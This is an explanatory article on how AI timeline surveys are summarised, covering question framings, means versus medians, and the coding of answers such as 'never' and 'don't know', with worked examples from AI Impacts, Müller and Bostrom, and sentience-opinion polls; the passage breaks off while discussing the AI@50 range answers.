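# Averaging timeline predictions and handling answers such as "never"

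## What a timeline poll collects and what an average of it means

A timeline prediction is a statement of when an event will happen, given as a date, a number of years from now, or probabilities over dates. Pollsters have gathered such predictions about artificial intelligence for more than fifty years. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list kept by the research project AI Impacts, includes 20 surveys. The oldest is Donald Michie's from 1972, in which 67 computer scientists and AI researchers estimated when a computer would show intelligence at adult human level. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run its own series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according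 to 1,580 researchers* covers a 2024 wave.

Readers and officials mostly see such a poll reported as a single date. For the 2023 wave the date was 2047, the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A VentureBeat headline gave this as 20 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a "median estimate". Readers will probably take that to mean the middle researcher's answer, but Grace and colleagues obtained it by averaging probability curves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reduces an expert panel's forecasts for a mathematics benchmark to two dates, 2027 and 2030. A ministry or company that plans around such a year relies, usually without knowing it, on the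 pollsters' decisions about how to word the question, which average to take, and how to handle people who answered "never".

### The forms a question can take

The simplest timeline polls ask for a single date. In 2005 Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on new technologies when the "computing power and scientific knowledge will exist to build machines" equivalent in function to the human brain, and the median answer was 2085. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how people interpret such a question. The same respondent could honestly answer 2035 because it seems the most likely single year, 2045 because they see even odds of reaching the milestone by then, or 2080 because they feel confident it will be reached by then.

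Other pollsters ask respondents to choose from a list of ranges. In 2007, Klein asked 888 people "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and the recorded median was the range 2030–2050. At the AI@50 conference a year earlier, the median was "more than 50 years". The last range on such a list has no upper limit, so a median that falls in it can't be converted to a date.

A poll that asks for a number of years may get calendar years instead. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe asking people "how many years until they thought each AI task would be feasible", at several levels of probability. Some respondents wrote 2033 instead of 10, so the researchers subtracted 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000. The unit also affects how large a change between polls looks. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) compares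 that year's forecast of 2059 with the 2016 forecast of 2061. The dates are only two years apart, but the waiting time fell from 45 years to 37, so the same results can look either stable or markedly shorter.

None of these forms, on its own, lets people express how sure they are. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the year by which they think an event has a stated chance of happening. At a 2011 conference, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked "by what year would you assign a 10%/50%/90% chance" of human-level machine intelligence, and told people they could answer "never". In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the chance that the event happens within a stated time. One item in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, and then to give the percentage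 chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. Someone who thinks the event is impossible can express that as a number by answering 0%.

Pollsters also combine forms. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Because 2050 is a conditional median, a person who gives both answers gives the event a 40% chance (half of 80%) of happening by 2050.

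Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random between the two framings and got very different answers. Respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found a similar gap for the job of retail salesperson. The median answer in the fixed-years framing was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people in the fixed-probabilities framing expected a 50% chance sooner than that. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

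The description of the event can matter even more. The combined forecast was 2047 from respondents asked about machines that can do all tasks, and 2116 from those asked about machines that can do all occupations. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues have no firm explanation for the gap of about 70 years. Two polls can therefore differ by decades even if their respondents hold the same views about AI.

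### Means, medians and curves

The mean of a set of answers is their sum divided by the number of answers. A weighted mean counts some answers more than others. It is the sum of each answer *x* times its weight *w*, divided by the sum of the weights, or Σ*wx* / Σ*w*. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if there is an even number of them. The weighted median is the answer at which the running total of the weights, starting from the lowest answer, passes half of the total weight.

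If three people answer 2, 5 and 8 years, the mean and the median are both 5 years. If the third person has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the weighted mean is (2 + 5 + 24) / 5 = 6.2 years. The weighted median is 8 years, because the running total of the weights goes 1, 2, 5 and first passes half the total weight, 2.5, at the third answer.

A few very large answers can pull the mean far above the median. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in the fixed-probabilities framing, Adamczewski reports a mean of 1,310 years and a median of 20. Among a thousand respondents, a single answer of a million years adds about 1,000 years to the mean but barely changes the median.

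A quantile is the value below which a given share lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The share may be of people or of one person's probability, and published figures do not always make clear which. In the same set of raw answers, the 15% quantile was 7 years and the 85% quantile was 50 years, which shows how much respondents differed from one another. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. This range shows how unsure the experts are about the date.

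A cumulative distribution function (CDF) is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. It never falls, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In the 2023 wave, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers as errors. Someone who answers 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 has given three points on a CDF. These are the median answers on high-level machine intelligence in the fixed-years framing. If a person thinks the event may never happen, their curve levels off below 100%.

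### What "the prediction" may refer to

Someone who asks what AI researchers predicted in 2023 may want to know what a typical researcher believed, how much researchers disagreed, or which date to plan for. No single statistic provides all three.

The median of the answers, in the form people gave them, is the natural summary of what a typical respondent believes. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median was 20 years to a 50% chance, or 2043. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability for 40 years ahead, or 2063, was 50%. The published 2047 is neither of these, and the mean of 1,310 years is no guide to what researchers commonly think. The median also needs some caution, because the middle answers for 10, 20 and 40 years may come from three different people. Adamczewski concedes that his phrase "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because he applies it to years for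 which nobody gave a direct answer.

This use of a poll does not require the respondents to be right. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives an example in *FAQ* (2025), her defence of its methods. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. Answers to the survey's questions on risk showed that some do, which would be true even if the worry were mistaken.

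An analyst needs quantiles or a plot of all the answers to show how opinion is spread. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and occupations and finds that a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. For occupations alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. A central value would fall between them, where there are few answers. Respondents may not notice how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

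Someone who wants a date to plan for needs a forecast. To make one, the analyst tries to combine everything the respondents know into one probability curve, which need not match any respondent's view. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each person's three points, then took the mean of all the curves at each year. That average curve crosses 50% in 2047.

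The case for such a forecast is that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Grace adds that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. But skill in AI research is not skill in forecasting, and a result that shifts by 17 years depending on how the question is framed is hard to treat as a measurement. Grace herself recommends reading the numbers as rough estimates. AI Impacts gave a similar warning about the 2022 figure, calling it the product of "a complicated aggregate forecast" and admitting that leaving out the answers about occupations had biased it. Adamczewski would report such a forecast as at least two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

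### A poll of ten people

In an invented poll, ten people say how many years remain until some event. They answer 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, "10 or more", "10 or more", "never" and "don't know".

Six of these are plain numbers. The other four are non-numeric, meaning they don't give a number on the question's scale. Spreadsheet functions for averages commonly skip text, so an analyst who enters the column unchanged will get the mean and median of only the six numbers. Their sum is 28, so the mean is 28 / 6, or about 4.7 years. The median is 4.5 years, halfway between 4 and 5.

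The two figures agree closely, but they are less reliable than that suggests because both leave out four of the ten people. The two who chose "10 or more" expect a longer wait than anyone who gave a number, and "never" is not a prediction of an early date either. The 4.7-year average therefore describes the views of only six of the ten people, and as a forecast it leaves out the possibility that the event never happens. A headline saying the event is less than five years away would match the answers of only three of the ten.

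## Deciding what "never", "10 or more" and "don't know" say

Of the four people in the invented poll who gave no number, three still gave some information about the date, and the fourth, who said "don't know", gave none. Analysts code answers like these, which means replacing each one with a number, a category or a missing value. To code an answer sensibly, they first have to work out what it shows about the respondent's view.

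### Answers that set a limit

"10 or more" is a right-censored answer, which means the analyst knows only its lower limit. The person may have 11 years in mind, or 300. The answer still counts towards the share of people who expect to wait at least ten years, but the analyst can't compute a mean that includes it without an assumption from outside the poll.

The last range on a list can also include people who do not expect the event at all, because without a "never" option they must either choose that range or skip the question. The analyst then can't separate them from people who expect a long wait. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, avoided this problem in one question by offering both "2100 or later" and "never". In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience, meaning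 the ability to perceive and feel things from a point of view of their own. The question asked for the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. The only other options were 2024 and 2034, so someone who expected 2060 had no good answer.

An answer of "already" sets the date of the poll as the latest possible date for the event. Analysts usually enter it as 0 years from now. The exact value for someone who thinks the event happened two years ago would be −2, but the difference rarely matters when other answers are 20 or 50 years. Leaving these people out matters much more, because it removes the earliest answers. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for a year, they accepted any year from 1950 onwards, so respondents could enter a date in the past.

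In the fixed-years framing, respondents express "already" as a probability for the current year. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a quarter of the public respondents gave 25% or more. Many of these people would have had trouble answering yes or no to whether such a system already existed.

### What "never" can mean

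A person who answers "never" may think the event is impossible, for example because they believe only living things can feel. They may think it is possible but expect people to prevent it. They may expect a catastrophe to end the research first. Or they may mean only that the event is too far off to be worth giving a date, in which case "never" is close to a right-censored answer.

These beliefs have different consequences for anyone who uses the poll. For example, a ministry considering a ban would want to know whether respondents had already assumed one. This is a realistic worry for questions about sentient AI (AI that can have feelings). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a nationally representative US sample in late 2024 supported a ban on developing it. People who support a ban don't necessarily expect one, but some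 of them may well have had a ban in mind when they thought about dates.

Pollsters can rule out some meanings of "never" with an instruction. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Respondents should then no longer answer "never" because they expect a nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation, but they could still mean "impossible" or "very late". It is unclear whether a worldwide legal ban counts as a "disruption", and respondents probably interpreted this differently.

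The instruction also makes the answers conditional on science continuing undisrupted. Suppose someone gives the event a 60% chance by 2060 under that condition, but thinks there is a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it. Their overall probability for 2060 is 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. A news report that gives the 60% without the condition overstates the probability this person assigns to the event. Dreksler and colleagues attached no such condition to their forecasting questions, so a "never" in their data can still reflect an expectation of catastrophe.

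The meaning of "never" also depends on the framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent may write "never" beside 90% and still expect the event to happen. If a person gives probability *q* to the event never happening, their cumulative distribution function levels off at 1 − *q*. Someone with *q* = 25% can name a year for a 50% chance, but their probability does not rise above 75%, so "never" is their only accurate answer for 90%. Counting that answer as a belief that the event is impossible would misread it.

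### "Don't know", refusals and blanks

A "don't know", a refusal and a blank all leave the date missing, and the harm depends on why. If a respondent's browser crashed, the gap has nothing to do with their views. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random", and an analyst who drops them loses only some precision. Younger people may instead skip the question more often than older people, while people of the same age hold similar views whether or not they answer. This is called "missing at random", which is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern. The analyst can correct for it by comparing people of the same age.

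Missing answers cause bias when they are "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of an answer being missing depends on what it would have been. For example, people who suspect that the date is centuries away may feel foolish writing it down and choose "don't know" instead. The remaining answers will then be too early overall, and this bias can't be detected from those answers alone.

The analyst can at least work out how far the "don't know" could move the median. If "never" ranks last and "10 or more" next to last, the median of the nine people who expressed a view in the ten-person poll is 6 years. Counting the "don't know" as the earliest date lowers the median to 5.5 years, and counting it as the latest raises it to 7. The median therefore stays within that range whatever the missing answer is, whereas the mean has no upper limit.

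Often, far more than one in ten poll respondents answer "don't know". Pauketat and colleagues asked whether sentient robots or AIs are possible, and 35% of the nationally representative sample answered yes, 25% no and 40% "not sure". If the analyst drops the unsure, the share of yes answers rises from 35% to 58%. When the researchers asked whether such AIs already exist, 17% answered yes, 45% no and 38% "not sure". Dropping the unsure here raises the share of yes answers from 17% to 27%.

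Some evidence suggests that these gaps are not random. The researchers put the same questions to a second sample from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. In that sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the nationally representative sample, and only 25% were unsure whether sentient AI exists. If familiarity makes people more willing to give a definite answer, excluding those who are unsure gives more weight to people who use AI. The two samples differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that familiarity has this effect.

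Missing answers can also distort an average if an analyst is careless. On several of their opinion questions, Dreksler and colleagues recorded "I don't know" as −88, a value no real answer could take. If an analyst used the same code in the ten-person poll and forgot to mark it as missing, the six numbers and the −88 would average −8.6 years.

### Five ways to treat them

Analysts have five main options for an answer with no number. Each depends on an assumption about the people who gave it.

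| Treatment | In the ten-person poll | What the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Use only the six numbers | The four others hold views similar to those of the six |
| Cap | Enter 10 for "10 or more" and some large number for "never" | The exact distance beyond the cap does not matter, and "never" amounts to a very late date |
| Treat as later than every date | Rank "10 or more" above 8, and "never" above both | Only the order of the answers matters |
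| Model as censored | Fit a curve in which two people lie somewhere above 10 | The late dates nobody stated follow the same pattern as the stated ones |
| Ask separately | Ask for the chance that the event ever happens, then for a date if it does | People can keep the two judgements apart |

Dropping a "don't know" is reasonable if it is random who gives that answer. That assumption is false for "10 or more", because both people who gave that answer said they expect a longer wait than any of the six. Dropping "never" is defensible only if the analyst presents the result as the date among people who expect the event at all, and states how many people that leaves out.

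A cap keeps everyone in the calculation, but the analyst has to invent a number for "never", and that number affects the weighted mean. Researchers may also assign numbers to answer categories. For the question that offered 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never", Dreksler and colleagues report group averages such as 2.36 for researchers and 2.51 for the public on subjective experience. They evidently numbered the options from 1 to 4, which makes the step from 2034 to "2100 or later" as large as the step from "2100 or later" to "never". The averages can show which group leans later, but they can't be converted into years.

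Ranking "never" after every date requires no invented number and works well with a median. It puts someone who thinks the event is impossible on the same scale as someone who expects it in 500 years, but this doesn't distort the median if fewer than half of the answers are "never". Censoring models also estimate how the late answers are spread. They suit "10 or more" better than "never", because an ordinary censoring model assumes that every respondent expects the event at some date.

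Asking separately is the only treatment the pollster has to choose before the poll. It also gives the most information, because a person who is 70% sure the event will happen no longer has to choose between a date and "never".

### Five years to sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In 2023, 20% of US adults said sentient AI already exists, 10% said it never will, and the weighted median forecast was five years. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by stating that US adults expect sentient AI "only in five years (median)". Most readers will take that figure to cover all adults.

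The survey describes who is included in the median in two ways. In one, the median excludes people who answered "never". In the other, it covers people who expect sentient AI in the future, which would also exclude the 20% who think it already exists.

An example with 100 adults illustrates the difference. Twenty say "already", ten say "never" and seventy name a number of years. This assumes that the first two groups do not overlap and that everyone else gave a number.

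On the first description, five years is the middle answer of 90 people, so about 45 of them are at or below it. Of those 45, 20 said "already" and the other 25 named five years or fewer. That would mean about 45% of all adults think that sentient AI exists or will exist within five years.

On the second description, five years is the middle answer among the 70 who named a number, and 35 of them gave five years or less. Adding the 20 who said "already" gives 55% of all adults.

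The headline "Most Americans expect sentient AI within five years" would therefore be right under the second description and wrong under the first. The median for all 100 people, with "never" ranked last, would be a little over five years under the first description and a little under five under the second. Many people probably answered exactly five because they like round numbers. That would make these shares less exact and could leave all the medians at five. The Sentience Institute has put the raw data on Mendeley Data, a public archive, so anyone can recompute the figure with and without the people who said "already".

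The 10% who said "never" are also a small group compared with the quarter of the nationally representative sample who said in the 2024 wave that sentient AI is not even possible. Someone who believes that should answer "never" when asked for a date. Opinion may have shifted between the waves, but the wording probably explains part of the gap. The AIMS question on dates begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now", which encourages people to give a number even if they doubt that the event will happen.

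Pauketat and colleagues ran the 2024 wave in November and December, with 1,099 people in the nationally representative sample and 1,510 from Prolific. In summarizing the series, they write that the US public expects sentient AI, human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence to emerge within two to five years. That summary leaves out both the "never" and the "already" answers. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no dates from it.

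### A question with no room for "never"

Dreksler and colleagues gave some respondents fixed years and others fixed probabilities in their main forecasting questions. Respondents given fixed probabilities had to type a year for each one and could not choose "never". Afterwards, both groups gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
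|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never exists | 10% | 25% |

The public's answers are inconsistent. The chance reaches 90% in 2075 according to one half of the sample but is only 60% in 2100 according to the other, so no single cumulative curve passes through both points.

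The answers on "never" explain much of the conflict. At least half of the public gave "never" a probability of 25% or more, so their own curves cannot rise above 75%. People like them still had to give a year for 90% in the fixed-probabilities question. The 50% question has the same problem for anyone who gave "never" more than 50%, because they could not truthfully name a year by which the event is 50% likely. A quarter of the public gave "never" 70% or more, and a quarter of the researchers gave it 50% or more.

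Respondents in this position can leave the box empty, type a year they don't believe, or type an absurdly distant one. The survey team excluded all years of 9999 or later, which may have removed some people whose real answer was "never". This probably had little effect on the medians, because the number of usable answers falls only from 244 to 239 among researchers and from 362 to 360 among the public between the 50% and 90% questions. However, anyone who typed such a year for all three probabilities would not show up in that comparison. Distant years below the cut-off stayed in the data and help explain why the public's mean year for 90% is 2282, two centuries after the median.

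Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option "may have led to earlier and therefore less reliable forecasts" in the fixed-probabilities framing. They also consider the forecasts as a whole more useful for understanding current attitudes than for predicting technology.

Median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two framings (p = 0.88), but that test compared only the year in which each person's fitted curve reaches 50%. With researchers and public combined, the average probability for 2050 is 50% in the fixed-years framing and 53% in the fixed-probabilities framing, so the test compared the framings close to where their average curves cross. The two halves of the sample differ much more on whether AI will have subjective experience by 2100, with averages of 65% and 77% and medians of 70% and 94%.

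The missing "never" option can't be the whole explanation, because the difference is reversed for 2034, where the average is 38% in the fixed-years framing and 28% in the fixed-probabilities framing. An option for people who doubt that the event will ever happen would do little to close a gap at such an early date. People who are given fixed years seem to spread their probability more widely at both ends, but this survey was not designed to find out why.

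The separate question on "never" also showed a difference between the groups that did not appear in the dates. The median year for an even chance was 2050 in both groups, and their median forecasts did not differ significantly. But the public gave "never" an average probability of 37%, significantly higher than the 29% given by AI researchers. The public sample came from Prolific, and Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users differed from a nationally representative sample on 82% of the AIMS items, so the exact figures for the public are best read with some caution.

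### Wording the question

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. A pollster who asks for a single date should offer "already", "never" and "don't know" as separate options, and should start the last range far enough in the future that few people will need it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the "never" option should read something like "my estimate never gets this high", so that someone who doubts that the chance will reach 90% does not seem to call the event impossible.

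Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone for the chance that the event never happens. This question adds only one line to the survey and lets the analyst check all the other answers against it. Asking it before the dates might work better, since respondents would then notice that if they give "never" a 25% chance, they can't name a year by which the event is 90% likely. Pollsters would have to test this, because the order of questions can change the answers. A short follow-up for people who give "never" a high probability could ask whether they mean that the event is impossible, that it will be deliberately halted or that a catastrophe will prevent it. If the pollster wants to exclude catastrophes, the instruction should name them and state whether legal bans are excluded too.

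"Don't know" is harder to handle. Offering it may lose two-fifths of the sample, as the AIMS question on possibility shows, but leaving it out forces people with no opinion to invent one. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to give their best guess in the question with four options, and after the main forecasts asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Median confidence was 51 for researchers and 52 for the public. Such a rating lets the analyst keep the guesses and check whether excluding the least confident respondents changes the result.

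Pollsters should write down the rules for coding answers before the first answer arrives, including any year beyond which an answer counts as "never" or as an error. They should then publish how many people gave each non-numeric answer. For the ten-person poll, they would report that six people gave numbers, two said "10 or more", one said "never" and one said "don't know".

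## How the number given to such answers moves a weighted mean

To compute a mean from the ten-person poll, an analyst must either assign numbers to the answers "10 or more" and "never" or leave out the people who gave them. A short formula gives the effect of either choice in any poll where the analyst knows how many people gave each kind of answer.

### The sensitivity formula

Let *m* be the weighted mean of the plain numbers, *c* the code that the analyst enters for the other answers, and *q* the share of the total weight that those coded answers carry. The plain numbers then carry a share of 1 − *q*, so they contribute (1 − *q*)*m* to the overall weighted mean *M*, and the coded answers contribute *qc*:

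*M*(*c*) = (1 − *q*)*m* + *qc*

If "never" answers carry a share *q* of the total weight, each year added to the number that stands for "never" adds *q* years to the mean. With a share of one tenth, raising that number from 100 years to 1,100 adds 100 years to the mean, and raising it from 100 to 10,100 adds 1,000. The effect does not level off, however large the number gets.

If *c* equals *m*, the mean stays at *m*. Leaving out people who answer "never" therefore gives the same mean as entering the average of everyone else's answers for them. Analysts may drop these answers because any number they could enter would be arbitrary, but this has the same effect on the mean as coding "never" as an ordinary date.

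Suppose the analyst of the ten-person poll drops the "don't know" answer and, at first, the "never" answer too. Eight people remain. Six gave plain numbers, which average about 4.67 years, and two said "10 or more", so those two answers have a quarter of the weight. Coding "10 or more" as 10 gives a mean of 0.75 × 4.67 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.0 years. Coding it as 20 gives 8.5 years.

The analyst now includes the "never" answer again and keeps 10 as the code for "10 or more". The other eight answers have a mean of 6.0, and the one "never" has a ninth of the total weight.

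| Code for "10 or more" | Code for "never" | Mean, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (left out) | 6.0 |
| 20 | none (left out) | 8.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 116.4 |

In the last row, one person's answer accounts for 111 of the 116.4 years. The median of the nine answers is 6 years under all three codes for "never", which is the main argument for using the median.

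Survey weights can make this worse, because *q* is a share of the total weight, not of the respondents. If the pollster reached too few people like the one who said "never" and gives that person a weight of 3 to compensate, *q* rises from 1/9 to 3/11. Coding "never" as 100 years then produces a mean of 31.6 years instead of 16.4.

### A false trend from dropping "never"

Leaving "never" out causes a different error when the pollster repeats the poll. Suppose that in the second round the person who said 8 years says "never", and everyone else answers as before. The numeric answers are now 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the mean falls from 4.7 years to 4.0. It has moved about eight months closer, even though one person has become more doubtful and nobody expects the event any sooner.

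If an answer *x* is removed from *n* equally weighted numeric answers with mean *m*, the new mean is *m* − (*x* − *m*) / (*n* − 1). It falls whenever *x* was above the mean. People who switch to "never" probably had late dates in mind already, so if their answers are dropped, growing doubt will usually make the mean forecast earlier.

The error also works in reverse. If the person who said "never" in the first round now answers 40 years, the mean of the plain numbers rises from 4.7 to 9.7 years. A journalist comparing the two rounds would report that people expect a longer wait, although the only change was that one more person now expects the event to happen.

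Leaving "never" answers out of the mean can mislead even in a large sample. In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 90 give numbers with a mean of 30 years and ten say "never". In the next wave, the only change is that ten people who had said 80 years switch to "never". The mean of the remaining 80 numbers is 23.75 years, so the wait seems to have shortened by about six years, although the share of "never" answers has doubled from 10% to 20%. Readers can see that increase only if the pollster publishes the share for both waves.

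Coding "never" as a number in both waves gets the direction of the change right, but the size of the change depends on the number the analyst chooses. If the person who said 8 in the ten-person poll switches to "never", coded as *c*, the mean of the nine answers rises by (*c* − 8) / 9. That is about 10 years if *c* is 100, and about 110 years if *c* is 1,000.

The code also has to stay the same from wave to wave. In the 2022 wave of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues entered the largest number that any other respondent had given, but in 2023 they entered 100,000,000 years. The 2022 rule also lets one eccentric answer set the code for everyone who said "never". If the person who said 8 in the ten-person poll had said 800, "never" would also become 800, and the mean would be 182 years.

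Comparing the raw means of those two waves would therefore have been worthless, and the researchers didn't do it. To test whether the shift could be due to chance, they compared trimmed means, which leave out equal shares of the lowest and highest answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the trimmed mean for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). The change in the number used to code "never" can't affect this result as long as the trimming removes all the "never" answers.

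The published dates also avoid the false trend. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest wave, says the December 2024 answers put a 50% chance at 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 wave. Through at least 2023, the published dates come from averaged probability curves. A respondent who moves from a late date to "never" lowers the average curve, which makes the combined date later, as it should.

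### The expert poll of 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the number of "never" answers along with the means, so readers can apply the formula to its poll. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled participants in AI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that a machine would exist that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a "never" box.

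The poll drew 170 responses from 549 invitations. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two of the groups once in each, so the number of people may be slightly lower. They left the "never" answers out of their averages. The last three columns of the table show the mean with a code for "never", assuming everyone else gave a year.

| Probability | Median | Published mean | "Never" answers | Mean with code 2500 | Mean with code 3000 | Mean with code 5000 |
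|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 | 2041 | 2047 | 2071 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 | 2098 | 2119 | 2201 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 | 2235 | 2318 | 2647 |

Of the 170 respondents, 28 said they would never be 90% confident, so *q* is 16.5% and every century added to the code adds 16.5 years to the mean. A code of 10,000 gives a mean of about 3470. Entering 2183 for all 28 gives the published mean of 2183. If some respondents skipped the question, *q* was higher and the code moves the mean even more.

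The three published means also describe different sets of people. If everyone answered, the mean for 50% covers 163 responses and the mean for 90% only 142. The other 21 people gave a year for 50% but "never" for 90%, and they probably expected the machine later than most respondents did. The 102-year gap between the two means is therefore probably too small.

Even without any "never" answers, the means are much later than the medians. Müller and Bostrom explain that an answer can be centuries later than the median but not centuries earlier, since nobody can choose a year in the past. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 396 years for the 90% question. One standard deviation below the mean is the year 1787, so the usual "mean plus or minus" summary makes no sense for these answers.

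A few late answers can also distort comparisons between groups. The four groups' medians for 90% span 28 years, from 2065 to 2093, while their means span 162 years, from 2130 to 2292. The latest mean is that of the Greek association, which had only 26 respondents. In a group of that size, one person who picks 5000 instead of 2100 adds 112 years to the mean.

For a 50% chance, even the order of the groups depends on whether the median or the mean is used. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence had a median of 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors. Their mean was 2073, a year later than the most cited authors' mean of 2072.

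Some sceptics are missing from the data. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. Two were earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third fell between the mean and the median. These answers don't support the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but three are too few to settle the matter. If people who would have ticked "never" were more likely to refuse, the true *q* for the invited groups was above 16.5%, and no choice of code would correct for that.

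The predicted dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the poll recorded opinion a decade before ChatGPT. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, so anyone can check how using other numbers for answers such as "never" would have changed the result.

### Very large numbers

A huge number typed by a respondent affects the mean in the same way as a large number used to code "never". Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers from the fixed-probabilities framing of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in years from the survey date.

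| Event | Probability | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks | 10% | 41 | 5 |
| Machines can do all tasks | 50% | 1,310 | 20 |
| Machines can do all tasks | 90% | 457,000 | 50 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 10% | 508,000 | 40 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 50% | 784,000 | 70 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 |

The mean of 457,000 years for a 90% chance on tasks almost certainly comes from answers coded as 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues had 875 usable responses in this framing. Four such answers would add 457,143 years to the mean, which matches Adamczewski's figure to the three digits he gives. If so, fewer than one respondent in 200 produced nearly the whole mean.

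The mean of 1,310 years for a 50% chance must have a different cause, because a single "never" coded as 100,000,000 would have added about 114,000 years to it. It must come from very large numbers that respondents typed themselves. With 875 people, a mean of 1,310 implies a total of about 1.15 million years. The 85% of respondents who answered 50 years or less can account for at most about 37,000 of those years, or about 3%. The rest comes from answers above 50 years, and a single answer of a million years would account for most of it.

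If an analyst chooses a modest number to stand for "never" but keeps every typed number, very large typed numbers can still raise the mean. Deleting answers above some limit would lower it, but the analyst would have to choose the limit. Like dropping the "never" answers, this would also remove the people who expect the longest wait.

Grace and colleagues write that their analysis was insensitive to the code of 100,000,000. That is plausible for their combined forecast, because they averaged probabilities, not years. A probability is always between 0% and 100%, so one person among 875 can move the average by at most 0.11 percentage points. But the same code makes a mean of the raw years meaningless.

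### Ranges with no upper end

When respondents choose from ranges, the analyst has to assign a number to every answer, not just to answers such as "never". For a range with two ends, that number is usually the midpoint.

Müller and Bostrom report how 123 participants at the AI@50 conference in 2006 answered when asked for the earliest time machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six chose "within 10 years", three chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

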